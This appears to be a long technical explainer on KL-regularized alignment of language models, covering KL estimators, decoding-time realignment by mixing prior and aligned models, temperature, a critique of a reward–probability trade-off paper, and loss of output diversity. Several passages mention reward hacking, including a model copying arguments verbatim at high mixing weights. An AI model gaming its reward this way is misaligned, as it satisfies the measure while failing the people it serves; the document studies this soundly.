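The derivation allows any distribution over responses, but a network can represent only some of them. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines rewards of 1 for valid responses and 0 for all others. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the prior restricted to valid responses, which preserves their variety. A network that cannot represent this distribution may score higher by repeating a few valid responses. With β = 0.01, giving invalid responses 10% of the time incurs a penalty of 0.1/β = 10 nats. Always giving one response that holds 1% of the prior's valid probability incurs a penalty of only about ln 100 = 4.6 nats. The paper describes such collapse as a qualitative prediction.

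Errors in computing the penalty can also change the result. Programs estimate the KL divergence from sampled responses, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that a correct estimate can still push the model in the wrong direction. The paper examines two estimators, K1 and K3, each of which can be used in either the reward or the training loss. K1 is the log-ratio of the trained model's probability to the prior's, and K3 is a less noisy alternative with the same average.

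| Estimator | Added to | Correct gradient on average | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Yes | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | No | Unstable |
| K3 | Reward | No | Collapse |
| K3 | Loss | No | Stable |

Putting K1 in the loss gives an average gradient of zero, so it adds noise without keeping the model near the prior. GRPO, a popular reinforcement-learning algorithm, puts K3 in the loss. For a single token, the average gradient of K3 is that of KL(P‖Q), with the arguments swapped. If each of the three replies were a single token, this penalty with β = 1 would lead to probabilities of 0.27, 0.25 and 0.48 instead of the intended 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. Shah and colleagues trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, and the version with the correct gradient performed better on mathematics and on science questions outside the training set. None of the four versions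 is exact when the responses come from an older copy of the model, as they often do in large training runs.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on an open model, describes a corrected version of K3 for that situation. It also reports that different subjects benefit from different penalties, and a weak penalty or none can work best for mathematics. So no single β describes the finished model, and the formula does not apply where there is no penalty.

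Other common practices also make the stated β a poor guide. Some developers periodically replace the prior in the penalty with the current model. If every round reached its optimum, round i would end at the optimum for β/i relative to the original prior. In experiments for *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), these resets nevertheless worked better than lowering β, which suggests that the path of training matters as well as its theoretical endpoint. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), citing experiments by Gao and colleagues, argues that an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping training at a chosen KL divergence.

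### Mixing the prior and the aligned model

Finding a good β normally means training one model for each value. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, show that, in theory, one aligned model is enough. Dividing β by a number λ multiplies the exponent by λ:

Q_(β/λ)(y) ∝ P(y) exp(λ r(y)/β)

The formula for the implied reward says that exp(r(y)/β) is proportional to Q_β(y) / P(y). Substituting this gives

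Q_(β/λ)(y) ∝ P(y) × [Q_β(y) / P(y)]^λ = P(y)^(1−λ) × Q_β(y)^λ

This is a geometric mixture of the two models, and neither the reward nor Z appears in it. Setting λ = 0 gives the prior and λ = 1 gives the aligned model. Values between 0 and 1 weaken the alignment, while values above 1 extrapolate to a smaller β than the one used in training.

For the three replies with λ = 0.5, the weights are √(0.6 × 0.28) = 0.41, √(0.3 × 0.38) = 0.34 and √(0.1 × 0.34) = 0.19. Rescaled, they become 0.44, 0.36 and 0.20, which matches the β = 2 row of the earlier table. With several aligned models, each trained on a different reward, the same derivation gives a mixture with a separate exponent for each model. Methods that combine "expert" and "anti-expert" models use similar products.

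### Why higher temperature does not restore the prior

Raising the temperature also makes an aligned model less certain, so it might seem to undo some of the alignment. It moves the probabilities somewhere else:

| Distribution | Curt | Neutral | Warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Aligned model, β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Mixture, λ = 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Aligned model at T = 2 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
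| Aligned model at T = 10 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

Since temperature never changes the order of the probabilities, the neutral reply stays the most probable at every temperature, whereas the prior favors the curt reply. No temperature can therefore recover the prior in this example. Applied to whole responses, temperature T gives

Q_β(y)^(1/T) ∝ P(y)^(1/T) × exp(r(y) / (βT))

The exponent 1/T weakens the reward's influence and flattens the prior, whereas mixing weakens only the reward's influence. The two methods agree if the prior is uniform, because it is already flat.

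The difference between mixing and raising the temperature matters most for nonsense. Suppose a garbled reply has a prior probability of one in a million and a reward of 0. Its probability is about 0.0000005 under the aligned model and 0.0000007 in the mixture. Sampling at T = 2 raises it to 0.0004, about 850 times its probability under the aligned model. A mixture with λ between 0 and 1 stays fluent where both models are fluent, which is why researchers also use mixing to regain variety lost in alignment.

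### Mixing one token at a time

The exact mixture needs a sum over all responses to rescale it, so Liu and colleagues mix the next-token distributions instead. As with temperature, raising probabilities to a power amounts to multiplying logits, so decoding-time realignment runs both models on the same text at every step and samples from

softmax(λ × aligned logits + (1−λ) × prior logits)

The token it draws becomes part of the context for both models.

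This only approximates the mixture of whole responses, for the same reason that low temperature only approximates the power distribution. Under the exact mixture, the weight of a next token v includes an additional factor

ζ(v) = Σ P(c | v)^(1−λ) × Q_β(c | v)^λ

where the sum runs over all possible continuations c. If the two models agree on everything that follows v, this factor is 1. If they disagree, it is below 1 for λ between 0 and 1, and above 1 for λ greater than 1. Mixing at each step leaves it out.

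Consider a prior that gives the two-token responses "aa", "ba" and "bb" probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, and an aligned model that gives them 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05. Both models start with b half of the time, so mixing at each step does so too, whatever λ is. The exact mixture takes into account that b can lead to the well-rewarded "ba":

| λ | Probability of b first, mixing at each step | Exact mixture |
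|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The approximation is good between the two models but worsens quickly beyond the aligned one. A model retrained with a smaller β could learn to start with b more often, but the step-by-step mixture cannot account for later tokens.

### Realigned and retrained models compared

Liu and colleagues tested the approximation by training separate models at several values of β and comparing them with mixtures. In a toy task, a small summarization model earned a reward of 0 for summaries of 40 to 50 tokens and −1 for all others. Mixtures and retrained models earned similar rewards and produced similar length distributions. Summaries from both got worse as λ rose, because the reward depended only on length.

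A more realistic test used summaries of Reddit posts and a reward model trained on human choices. The aligned model had β = 0.1, and λ ran from 0.5 to 10, equivalent to β from 0.2 down to 0.01. Google's PaLM 2 compared summaries of 1,000 posts. The mixtures and retrained models generally had similar win rates, even for λ above 1, and by both sets of results, the original β had been too high.

Liu and colleagues also measured how often each model assigned a higher average log-probability per token to the summary people preferred than to the one they rejected. Here the results were less favorable to mixing: mixtures and retrained models were close at small λ, but the gap grew as λ increased, as the theory predicts. Win rates may not reveal this gap, because a judge can like summaries from two different distributions equally well. The evidence therefore supports using mixtures to find a promising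 β more than using them as an exact substitute for retraining.

Liu and colleagues used it this way with Zephyr-7b, an open chat model trained with β = 0.1. They tried values of λ from 0 to 2 on MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions that GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10. The best score was near λ = 1, but λ = 0.5 came close, so they retrained the model with β = 0.2. The new model scored slightly lower on MT-Bench, at 7.23 compared with 7.37 for the original, but recovered most of the mathematical ability lost in alignment. It solved 30.0% of GSM8K problems, while the original solved 12.7% and the prior 36.5%.

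In the example responses, raising λ improved alignment at first, but the highest values introduced errors into the text. Asked how to make a fake credit card, Zephyr gave instructions at λ = 0, expressed disapproval before offering a general overview at λ = 1/6, and warned against the idea at λ = 1. At λ = 10 it still gave a warning, but words ran together. In another task, a PaLM 2 model had to turn a list of arguments into prose without adding anything. It invented claims at λ = 0.011 and followed the list at λ = 2. At λ = 5 it copied the arguments word for word and inserted stray characters.

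Liu and colleagues attribute the copying to reward hacking, which a model retrained with a very small β might also show. The stray characters probably appear because, for λ above 1, the mixture divides by a power of the prior's probability, which magnifies errors in the tail. Suppose an unsuitable token has a probability of 10^−7 under the prior and 10^−5 under the aligned model. Its weight before rescaling is 10^−10 / 10^−7 = 0.001 at λ = 2 and 10^−15 / 10^−14 = 0.1 at λ = 3. Training does little to make such tiny probabilities accurate, yet at λ = 3 this token could compete with sensible ones.

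Running two models doubles decoding time and memory use. Averaging the weights of the two networks avoids this, but the averaged model scored lower on MT-Bench than the mixture of logits.

### Building the control into one model

Two papers from 2025 propose ways to provide the same control with a single model. In *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025) insert a copy of the network's bottom layer below the original layers. They set some of its weights to zero so that it initially passes its input through unchanged, then train only this layer on human preferences. To generate text, they run the network with and without the new layer and mix the two sets of logits using a weight λ that the user chooses.

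The table shows results for two models. The Arena-Hard column shows the percentage of comparisons that a model wins, as judged by another language model. The MT-Bench column covers only the second question in each conversation.

| λ | Qwen2.5-7B: Arena-Hard | GSM8K | MT-Bench, second turn | Llama-3.1-8B: Arena-Hard | GSM8K | MT-Bench, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3 | 82.2 | 7.01 | 3.6 | 57.0 | 6.43 |
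| 0.5 | 30.5 | 77.8 | 7.53 | 14.0 | 60.1 | 7.03 |
| 1 | 45.1 | 72.7 | 6.70 | 24.4 | 60.7 | 7.13 |
| 1.5 | 50.8 | 69.0 | 5.94 | 29.8 | 57.9 | 7.31 |
| 2 | 50.3 | 65.5 | 5.58 | 34.3 | 54.7 | 7.04 |

Arena-Hard scores rose well above their level at λ = 1, but Qwen's GSM8K score fell 17 points between λ = 0 and λ = 2. The best λ therefore depends on both the model and the task.

*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compares this design with decoding-time realignment. At λ = 2, a mix of two complete Qwen models had a 58.0% win rate on Arena-Hard and scored 8.28 on the second turn of MT-Bench. The researchers attribute the single model's second-turn losses to preference data containing only single-turn conversations. But the complete aligned model was trained on the same data and scored 7.80, above the prior's 7.01, so training only one layer is probably part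 of the cause.

The savings are mostly in training and weight storage. Training the extra layer took 50 minutes, compared with 3 hours and 35 minutes for the whole Qwen model. Generation still sends two streams through the remaining layers, which doubles the memory for stored context (the key-value cache) and slows the output.

To avoid the double computation, Zhu and colleagues also trained a single network to imitate the mixture at a fixed λ. The prior was a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the aligned model was a version of it trained further with reinforcement learning on mathematics. The table shows the percentage of problems solved and the average response length.

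| λ | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Tokens per AIME response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (prior) | 30.0 | 80.2 | 12,602 |
| 0.5 | 38.3 | 83.7 | 10,678 |
| 1 (aligned model) | 37.5 | 85.2 | 8,520 |
| 1.5 | 41.3 | 85.2 | 8,091 |
| 2 | 37.5 | 85.0 | 7,441 |
| 5 | 31.3 | 84.0 | 6,297 |
| 10 | 29.6 | 81.6 | 6,004 |

Extrapolation shortened the responses further, with little loss of accuracy up to λ = 2. The lead at λ = 1.5 on AIME is 9 of 240 responses and could be due to chance. Some of the gain over the prior may come from responses that finished before the limit of 16,384 tokens. Each imitation took 200 training steps, but the network has one fixed λ, so a user who wants a different strength has to train another network.

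In a further experiment, they trained the extra layer of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on short solutions, so that raising λ from 0 to 1 moved the model from long reasoning to short answers. With λ below 0, the model reasoned at greater length than the original and gained nearly 4% in accuracy on average across three mathematics tests.

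## The trade-off between reward and prior probability

Mixing requires running both the prior and the aligned model at every step. Tan and colleagues propose a control that needs only the aligned model. They argue that in large samples from that model, higher average reward goes with lower average probability under the prior, and that the choice of sampling adaptor determines the balance between the two. They give a proof of the first claim, but the second rests on experiments, and the proof supports it less than it seems to.

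### The proposition and its proof

Let Q be the optimal aligned model, whose probabilities are proportional to P(y) exp(r(y)/β). Taking logarithms gives, for every response y to a prompt,

ln P(y) + r(y)/β = ln Q(y) + ln Z

Z is the same for all responses to the prompt, so if two responses are equally probable under Q, the one with the higher reward must be less probable under the prior. With β = 1, the left side is −0.51 for the curt reply, −0.20 for the neutral one and −0.30 for the warm one. These totals differ only because the replies have different probabilities under Q.

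Such differences average out in a large sample. If someone draws N responses independently from Q, the average of −ln Q(y) approaches the entropy H(Q). Chebyshev's inequality limits the chance of a large deviation:

Pr(|average of −ln Q(y) − H(Q)| ≥ ε) ≤ V / (Nε²)

V is the variance of −ln Q(y) across single responses. The typical set consists of the samples whose average −ln Q(y) lies within ε of the entropy. For small ε, ten A's in a row from the five-token example fall well outside this set.

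Replacing ln Q(y) with ln P(y) + r(y)/β − ln Z turns this into the proposition. With probability at least 1 − V/(Nε²),

|average ln P(y) + average r(y)/β + C| < ε, where C = H(Q) − ln Z

C does not depend on the sample, so nearly all large samples lie close to a line with slope −β on a graph of average reward against average ln P. For the three replies, C is 1.09 − 0.77 = 0.32 and V is 0.015. In a sample of 1,000 replies, the sum of the two averages is within 0.02 of −0.32 with a probability of at least 96%.

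The proof needs H(Q) and V to be finite, which is not true of every language model. For example, a model that writes only runs of the letter a, with probability 1/log₂(t+1) − 1/log₂(t+2) for a run of length t, has infinite entropy. Tan and colleagues show that transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, meet both conditions because their end-of-text probability never falls below a fixed positive value. They also prove a stronger bound for transformers, in which the chance of a deviation shrinks exponentially with N.

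### A point on the line

In a large sample, average reward and average ln P are each close to a fixed value, and so is their sum. In samples of 1,000 replies, average reward is 1.06 with a standard error of 0.025, and average ln P is −1.39 with a standard error of 0.023. Plain samples therefore cluster around a single point on the line rather than spreading along it.

The proposition does not imply a negative correlation either. For N independent responses to a prompt, the averages of ln P and r have covariance Cov(ln P, r)/N and variances Var(ln P)/N and Var(r)/N. N cancels in the correlation, so the averages have the same correlation as ln P and r do for single responses. If responses with higher prior probability tend to earn more reward, then large plain samples with higher average ln P also tend to have higher average reward. These samples still satisfy the proposition because they all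 lie very close to one point on the line.

A spread along the line can therefore only come from sampling in different ways.

### From one model to many sampling rules

In an appendix, Tan and colleagues connect the trade-off to sampling adaptors. They consider normalization over whole responses and, for simplicity, assume that the adaptor only removes tokens, without changing the relative probabilities of the rest, and that it keeps the same tokens whether it acts on the prior or on the aligned model. The result is the truncated prior reweighted by the reward, where each remaining response y has probability proportional to P(y) exp(r(y)/β) and all others have probability zero. They infer that top-k raises average probability under the prior and therefore, by the trade-off, lowers average reward.

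The assumption about relative probabilities excludes temperature, which is the main control in their experiments. When the assumption about identical sets fails, the prediction can reverse. Suppose each of the three replies is a single token. Top-k with k = 2 then keeps curt and neutral under the prior, but neutral and warm under the aligned model with β = 1. Restricting the aligned model to its own top two replies raises average reward from 1.06 to 1.48 and lowers average ln P from −1.39 to −1.73. Restricting it to the prior's top two would instead lower average reward to 0.58.

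A more general difficulty is that the constant changes. For any distribution S from which one samples responses to a prompt, averaging the first equation in this section gives

average ln P(y) + average r(y)/β = ln Z − H(S, Q)

The cross-entropy H(S, Q) equals H(Q) for plain sampling, but adaptors are designed to change it. Truncation usually lowers it, and a higher temperature raises it. Each adaptor therefore has its own line, parallel to the original one, but the proof does not determine where on that line its samples will fall.

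The first version of *A Fundamental Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (Tan, Valvoda and colleagues, 2024) stated that the constant must stay the same. It used Metropolis–Hastings to turn an adaptor's responses back into samples from the unmodified aligned model. If that correction worked perfectly, every adaptor would produce the same averages, leaving nothing to control. The version published at a conference in November 2024 instead uses Metropolis–Hastings to sample from the adaptor's own distribution over whole responses, and no longer states the condition on the constant. Both versions report the same correlations for the main experiment.

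### The experiments

The toy experiment uses 1,000 objects in place of responses. Tan and colleagues drew random probabilities Q for the aligned model, made a prior P by rescaling them and adding noise, and defined the reward as ln(Q/P). They tuned the noise so that objects with higher prior probability tended to have higher reward, with a rank correlation of +0.43. They then built 1,000 samples of 100,000 objects each, forcing the samples to spread evenly over ten bands of average ln P. Among the samples in the typical set, the correlation between average ln P and average reward was −0.92.

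With this definition of reward and β = 1, ln P and the reward add up to ln Q for every object. Selecting samples whose average ln Q is close to −H(Q) therefore selects samples near the line, and forcing them to spread over ten bands makes them vary along it. The result illustrates the algebra but could hardly have come out differently. Tan and colleagues also note that a typical sample was about 10^84 times as probable as an atypical one. That ratio compares individual samples, and ordinary sampling would almost never produce samples in the outlying bands.

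The main experiment used the same Llama 2 model as the comparison of the two normalizations, with the prior and reward model from its training. For each of 1,000 prompts, Tan and colleagues generated two responses under every sampling scheme. The schemes combined five temperatures from 0.5 to 1.5 with top-k at 30 and 50, top-p at 0.90 and 0.95, η-sampling and locally typical sampling. Tan and colleagues report 25 schemes, although six settings at five temperatures would make 30. They recorded each response's reward and its log-probability under the prior.

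A third experiment used a model based on Mistral 7B and trained with DPO on 192,000 examples of preferences about style, informativeness and harmlessness. There was no separate reward model, so the experiment used the implied reward instead.

| Experiment | Single responses (rank correlation) | Sample averages |
|---|---|---|
| Toy model | +0.43 | −0.92 |
| Llama 2 7B with a reward model | +0.38 | −0.93 |
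| Mistral 7B with DPO | positive | −0.97 |

In the Llama experiment, higher temperatures gave lower average prior probability and higher average reward. At T = 1, every truncation rule gave higher prior probability and lower reward than plain sampling.

The 50,000 points behind the correlation of −0.93 contain little more information than 25 points, one for each scheme. To get many averages from each scheme, Tan and colleagues drew 200,000 responses with replacement from its 2,000 stored ones, applied the Metropolis–Hastings step, and repeated this 2,000 times. An average of 200,000 draws varies only about 1/450 as much as a single response, so each scheme's averages form a tight cluster that is practically one point. Generating a new set of 2,000 responses would move the average about ten times as far as the resampling does. With 25 independent points, a correlation of −0.93 would have a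 95% interval from −0.97 to −0.85, but these points share prompts and only five temperatures, so they are not independent. The pattern is still strong, but it is a relationship across a few schemes for one model.

The DPO correlation is harder to interpret because the prior's log-probability enters both quantities. The appendix gives the reward as Q(y)/P(y), presumably meaning its logarithm, ln Q(y) − ln P(y). Subtracting ln P from an unrelated quantity produces a difference that correlates negatively with ln P. If average ln P and average ln Q varied equally and independently between schemes, the correlation between average ln P and this reward would be −0.71. In reality the two averages probably rise and fall together, so the result of −0.97 implies that the prior's log-probability varied more between schemes than the aligned model's. This isn't evidence that people would prefer the responses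 with the higher reward.

Both versions of the paper state that top-p with p = 0.95 gave lower average reward than top-p with p = 0.90, and call this expected. But p = 0.90 truncates more, so by the paper's reasoning it should give higher prior probability and lower reward. It should also be further from plain sampling, which had the highest reward at T = 1. Either the sentence swaps the two settings, or this result contradicts the rule that stricter truncation lowers reward.

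### Simpson's paradox

Single responses with a higher prior probability tended to earn more reward, while schemes with a higher average prior probability earned less. This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship reverses between individual cases and groups. The idea of looking for it here comes from *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation* (Lim, Vylomova and colleagues, 2024).

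A good translation is both accurate and fluent. Lim and colleagues measured accuracy by p(x | y), the probability a translation model gives the source sentence x given the translation y, and fluency by p(y). By Bayes' rule, the probability of y as a translation of x is proportional to the product of the two. Good translations of the same sentence all have a product near the maximum, so the more accurate ones must be less fluent. Across three German translations of "I issued you a refund of the book", human ratings of accuracy rose from 23.0 to 25.0 as ratings of fluency fell from 25.0 to 23.0.

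Most source sentences showed this trade-off in all three collections that Lim and colleagues studied. Across each whole collection, however, the correlation between the two log-probabilities was positive, between 0.63 and 0.69, presumably because some sentences are easier to translate than others. Human ratings also traded off within most source sentences, but their correlation across a whole collection was 0.39 in one case and −0.09 in the other.

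Differences between prompts could cause the reversal in the Llama experiment in the same way. Consider one easy and one hard prompt, each answered at a low and a high temperature:

| | ln P | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt, low temperature | −50 | 4.0 |
| Easy prompt, high temperature | −70 | 4.5 |
| Hard prompt, low temperature | −150 | 0.0 |
| Hard prompt, high temperature | −170 | 0.5 |

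Across the four responses, the correlation between log-probability and reward is +0.95, because responses to the easy prompt have both higher probabilities and higher rewards. But from low to high temperature, the average log-probability falls from −100 to −120, while the average reward rises from 2.0 to 2.5.

Tan and colleagues instead attribute the negative correlation to typicality, regardless of how reward and prior probability are related across single responses. But averaging independent samples from one distribution leaves the correlation unchanged, so typicality cannot reverse its sign. The reversal must come from differences between the sampling schemes.

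The correlation of +0.38 is also difficult to interpret on its own because it pools responses to different prompts. Training depends only on reward differences between responses to the same prompt, so its objective does not determine whether an answer to one prompt should score higher than an answer to another. Computing the correlation separately for each prompt would avoid this problem, and the experiment produced enough responses to do so, about 50 per prompt.

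### When higher temperature raises reward

The most surprising result is that reward rose with temperature. Raising the temperature usually leaves the quality of single responses unchanged or lowers it. Truncation probably helped maintain response quality at T = 1.5, but that explains only why reward did not collapse, not why it rose.

For temperature applied to whole responses, a short formula determines the direction. As 1/T rises, the average reward for a prompt changes at the rate

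Cov(r, ln Q) = Cov(r, ln P) + Var(r)/β

with all terms computed over responses at the current temperature. Raising the temperature favors responses that are less probable under the aligned model. It raises reward only if those responses tend to be the better ones, and the following figures for the three replies show that this depends on the model. The last two columns reverse the rewards, so that the curt reply earns 2 and the warm one 0.

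| T | β = 2: ln P | Reward | β = 1: ln P | Reward | β = 1, reversed: ln P | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.96 | 0.58 | −1.43 | 1.12 | −0.53 | 1.97 |
| 1 | −1.12 | 0.76 | −1.39 | 1.06 | −0.65 | 1.81 |
| 2 | −1.22 | 0.87 | −1.36 | 1.03 | −0.87 | 1.54 |

Only the weakly aligned model with β = 2 behaves like the Llama model. Its best reply is still its least probable one, so raising the temperature, which flattens the distribution, increases the reward. With β = 1, training has already made the warm reply more probable than the curt one, and a higher temperature lowers the reward. With the rewards reversed, the prior favors the best reply, and a higher temperature lowers both averages, so there is no trade-off. The proposition holds for plain samples from all three models.

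Even the β = 2 model does not move along the line in the proposition. Between T = 0.5 and T = 2, average ln P falls by 0.27. On a line with slope −2, reward would rise by 0.53, but it rises by only 0.29. Some shortfall is inevitable because ln Q is constant along the line, whereas raising the temperature makes responses with low ln Q more common. The shortfall would not show up in a correlation, which measures how closely the points fit some straight line, not whether that line's slope is −2.

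In the exact form of the mixture of prior and aligned model, average reward changes with the weight λ at the rate Var(r)/β. This rate is never negative, so raising λ never lowers average reward, regardless of which outputs are likely under the prior.

The formula for temperature also makes the two Llama correlations hard to reconcile. Var(r)/β is never negative, so reward can rise with temperature only if Cov(r, ln P) among responses to the same prompt is negative enough to outweigh it. If the positive correlation across single responses also held within prompts, a higher temperature would have lowered the reward. The relationship may be negative within prompts, as in the translation data. Or the trained model may be far from the optimum, or temperature may behave differently when applied token by token than when applied to whole responses. The reward model may also have misjudged unusual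 text.

Human ratings make it less obvious that reward and prior probability are negatively related among responses to the same prompt. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt that raters had judged equally correct. The raters tended to give the higher helpfulness rating to the response that was more probable under a language model without preference training. Zhang and colleagues modeled perceived helpfulness as a response's true usefulness plus a multiple of its log-probability, and estimated the multiple at 0.57 ± 0.07 with one such language model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another. But they used log-probability per token, while Tan and colleagues used the total for the whole response, which also depends on length.

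### Response length

Each additional token multiplies a response's probability by a number below 1. Long responses therefore have low total log-probabilities even when every word is predictable, a problem that Lim and colleagues also mention for their measure of fluency. Suppose each token lowers ln P by 1 nat and adds 0.01 to the reward. A scheme with an average length of 100 tokens then has an average ln P of −100 and a reward of 1.0, and one with an average of 150 tokens has −150 and 1.5. Reward and ln P are perfectly negatively correlated across the two schemes, although neither picks better words.

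Reward models of the same period often favored longer responses. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found correlations between reward and length of 0.72 for answers to general questions, 0.55 for technical answers and 0.67 for dialogues. They then trained Llama 7B models with reinforcement learning against these rewards and compared responses of similar length before and after training. Improvement at a given length accounted for only 2% of the total gain in reward for general questions, 27% for dialogues and 53% for technical answers. Much of the rest came from longer responses, which for general questions grew from an average of 100 tokens to 230.

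Not all newer reward models share this preference. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics, pairing an incorrect answer with either a concise or a padded version of a correct one. Length affected the scores of all five, but in different directions. An older model gave padded answers higher scores, while several newer ones gave them lower scores, sometimes low enough that a concise wrong answer scored higher than a padded correct one. The direction of the effect therefore has to be measured for each reward model.

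Length can explain the line across sampling schemes only if higher temperatures also produce longer responses, which is plausible but not certain. Raising the temperature makes stopping less likely where the end-of-text token is the most likely next token, but makes an early stop more likely where that token is unlikely. In La Rosa's tests, responses from several models reached the length limit much more often at T = 1.3 than at T = 0.7.

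A simple preference for length cannot explain both Llama correlations, because it would make the correlation between single responses negative too. Both could still arise if longer answers earned more reward within each prompt, but prompts that call for long answers earned less reward overall. Tan and colleagues do not report response lengths. Comparing the schemes at similar lengths, as Singhal and colleagues did, would show how much of the rise in reward is not due to longer responses.

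## Restoring variety lost in alignment training

Average reward and average prior probability describe a typical response, not how much a model's responses to the same prompt differ. Someone who asks ten times for a summer destination may want ten different suggestions. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) drew ten responses per prompt for a set of open-ended chat prompts and grouped those with the same meaning. Llama-3-8B gave 8.13 distinct responses per prompt on average, and its aligned version gave 2.58. The aligned version's responses were much better, with an average reward of 7.62 compared with 1.28.

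Llama-3-8B is a base model, trained only to predict text. The prior in earlier sections is often a base model that has also undergone supervised fine-tuning on examples of good responses. Most studies of lost variety start from the base model, so they measure the combined effect of fine-tuning and preference training.

### How narrow aligned models are

In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured a model's branching factor, e^(H/N), where H is the entropy of the whole response and N is its length in tokens. Like perplexity, it can be read as the number of equally likely options at each step. They drew 50 responses per prompt from Llama 2 and Llama 3 models at T = 1, with top-p at 0.9. The aligned models' branching factors were two to five times lower overall than those of the base models. The gap was widest at the start of a response, where the branching factor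 could be 1.2 rather than 12. A step at which one token has probability 0.955 and another has 0.045 has a branching factor of 1.2.

Aligned models show the same narrowness in tasks that call for randomness. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked Llama 3.1 models for a random integer from 0 to 10, collecting 1,500 answers from each. The base models' answers were fairly close to uniform. Four aligned versions strongly favored 7, and their answers were roughly ten or more times as far from uniform. The models also played rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that could see their move probabilities. A perfectly random player would break even. The 70-billion-parameter base model lost 15 more rounds per hundred than it won, compared with 50 more for Meta's aligned version.

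The best-known evidence for ordinary requests comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). They collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended queries, then compared the responses by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. For responses from the same model, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from different models were also alike, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, and two Qwen models wrote the same self-help motto word for word.

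A similarity of 0.8 is weaker evidence of convergence than it looks, because responses that express different ideas can also reach it. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared responses to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after accounting for this. Counting ideas directly also showed convergence. When they asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the responses mentioned a river. But time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, and people have compared it to a river since antiquity. Neither study has a human baseline, so they can't show whether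 the models' responses are less varied than people's.

### Which stage of training narrows the outputs

Some developers release their models at every stage of training. The table combines measurements from Yang and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026). The rows use different measures, so only values within the same row are comparable.

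| Model and measure | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open preference-training pipeline, branching factor in stories | 4.05 | 2.35 | 2.17 |
| Tulu 3 70B, variety of meaning in poems (%) | 45.4 | 20.8 | 10.8 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, share of base variety (%) | 100 | 62 | 39 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think, share of base variety (%) | 100 | 38 | 34 |

Supervised fine-tuning caused most of the loss of variety in every row, though this isn't true of every model. The branching factor of the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2, for example, fell more during DPO. Where fine-tuning does cause most of the loss, a geometric mixture of the aligned model with a prior that has already been fine-tuned can restore only the smaller part that preference training removed. In the first row that is 0.18 of a total loss of 1.88, or about a tenth. Restoring the rest requires mixing with the base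 model.

Training data and training method both affect how much variety a model keeps. Olmo 3 Think was trained on reasoning written by two teacher models, while the Instruct version used a wider range of sources. Instruct started from the Think checkpoint, which had already lost variety, but it regained a median of 40% of the lost variety during its own fine-tuning. Versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept an average of 93% of the base model's variety.

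### How much of the loss is intended

A fall in variety after alignment is not proof of harm, because alignment is supposed to make bad answers rare, and wrong answers tend to differ from each other more than right ones do. Some of the 8.13 distinct responses from Llama-3-8B were presumably distinct because they were off topic.

Karouzos and colleagues tested this by drawing 16 responses per prompt and measuring variety among all responses, then among only the correct ones. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, only 38% of the loss remained when they counted just the correct programs, so most of it came from removing errors. On IFEval, which checks whether a response obeys instructions about its form, 83% remained. The IFEval figure probably overstates the loss of variety among good responses, since a response can satisfy a word limit and still be poor.

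Creative writing can't be scored against correct answers. Both aligned Olmo models lost 63% of the base model's variety on story prompts, but a language model acting as judge chose their stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time. In West and Potts's small poetry contest, human judges rated the base model's poem the most original on all four topics but the most pleasant on none. When asked which poem they preferred, judges chose an aligned model's poem on three of the topics. Whether the reduced variety is a loss depends on whether the user wants one agreeable poem or an unusual one.

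Part of the narrowing serves neither purpose. If raters favor text that is probable under a base model, as the ratings in the previous section suggest, the reward is a response's true usefulness u(y) plus m × ln P(y). Putting this into the formula for the optimal aligned model gives

Q(y) ∝ P(y)^(1 + m/β) × exp(u(y)/β)

Among equally useful responses, alignment training raises the ratios between their prior probabilities to the power 1 + m/β. If m equals β, a joke that was twice as probable as another equally good one becomes four times as probable. Zhang and colleagues regard this effect as a pervasive cause of lost variety that would persist even with perfect optimization.

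### What temperature can recover

In this idealized case, sampling whole responses at temperature T = 1 + m/β exactly cancels the extra exponent and restores the prior's ratios among equally useful responses. But it divides the weight on usefulness by T, so less useful responses also become more likely.

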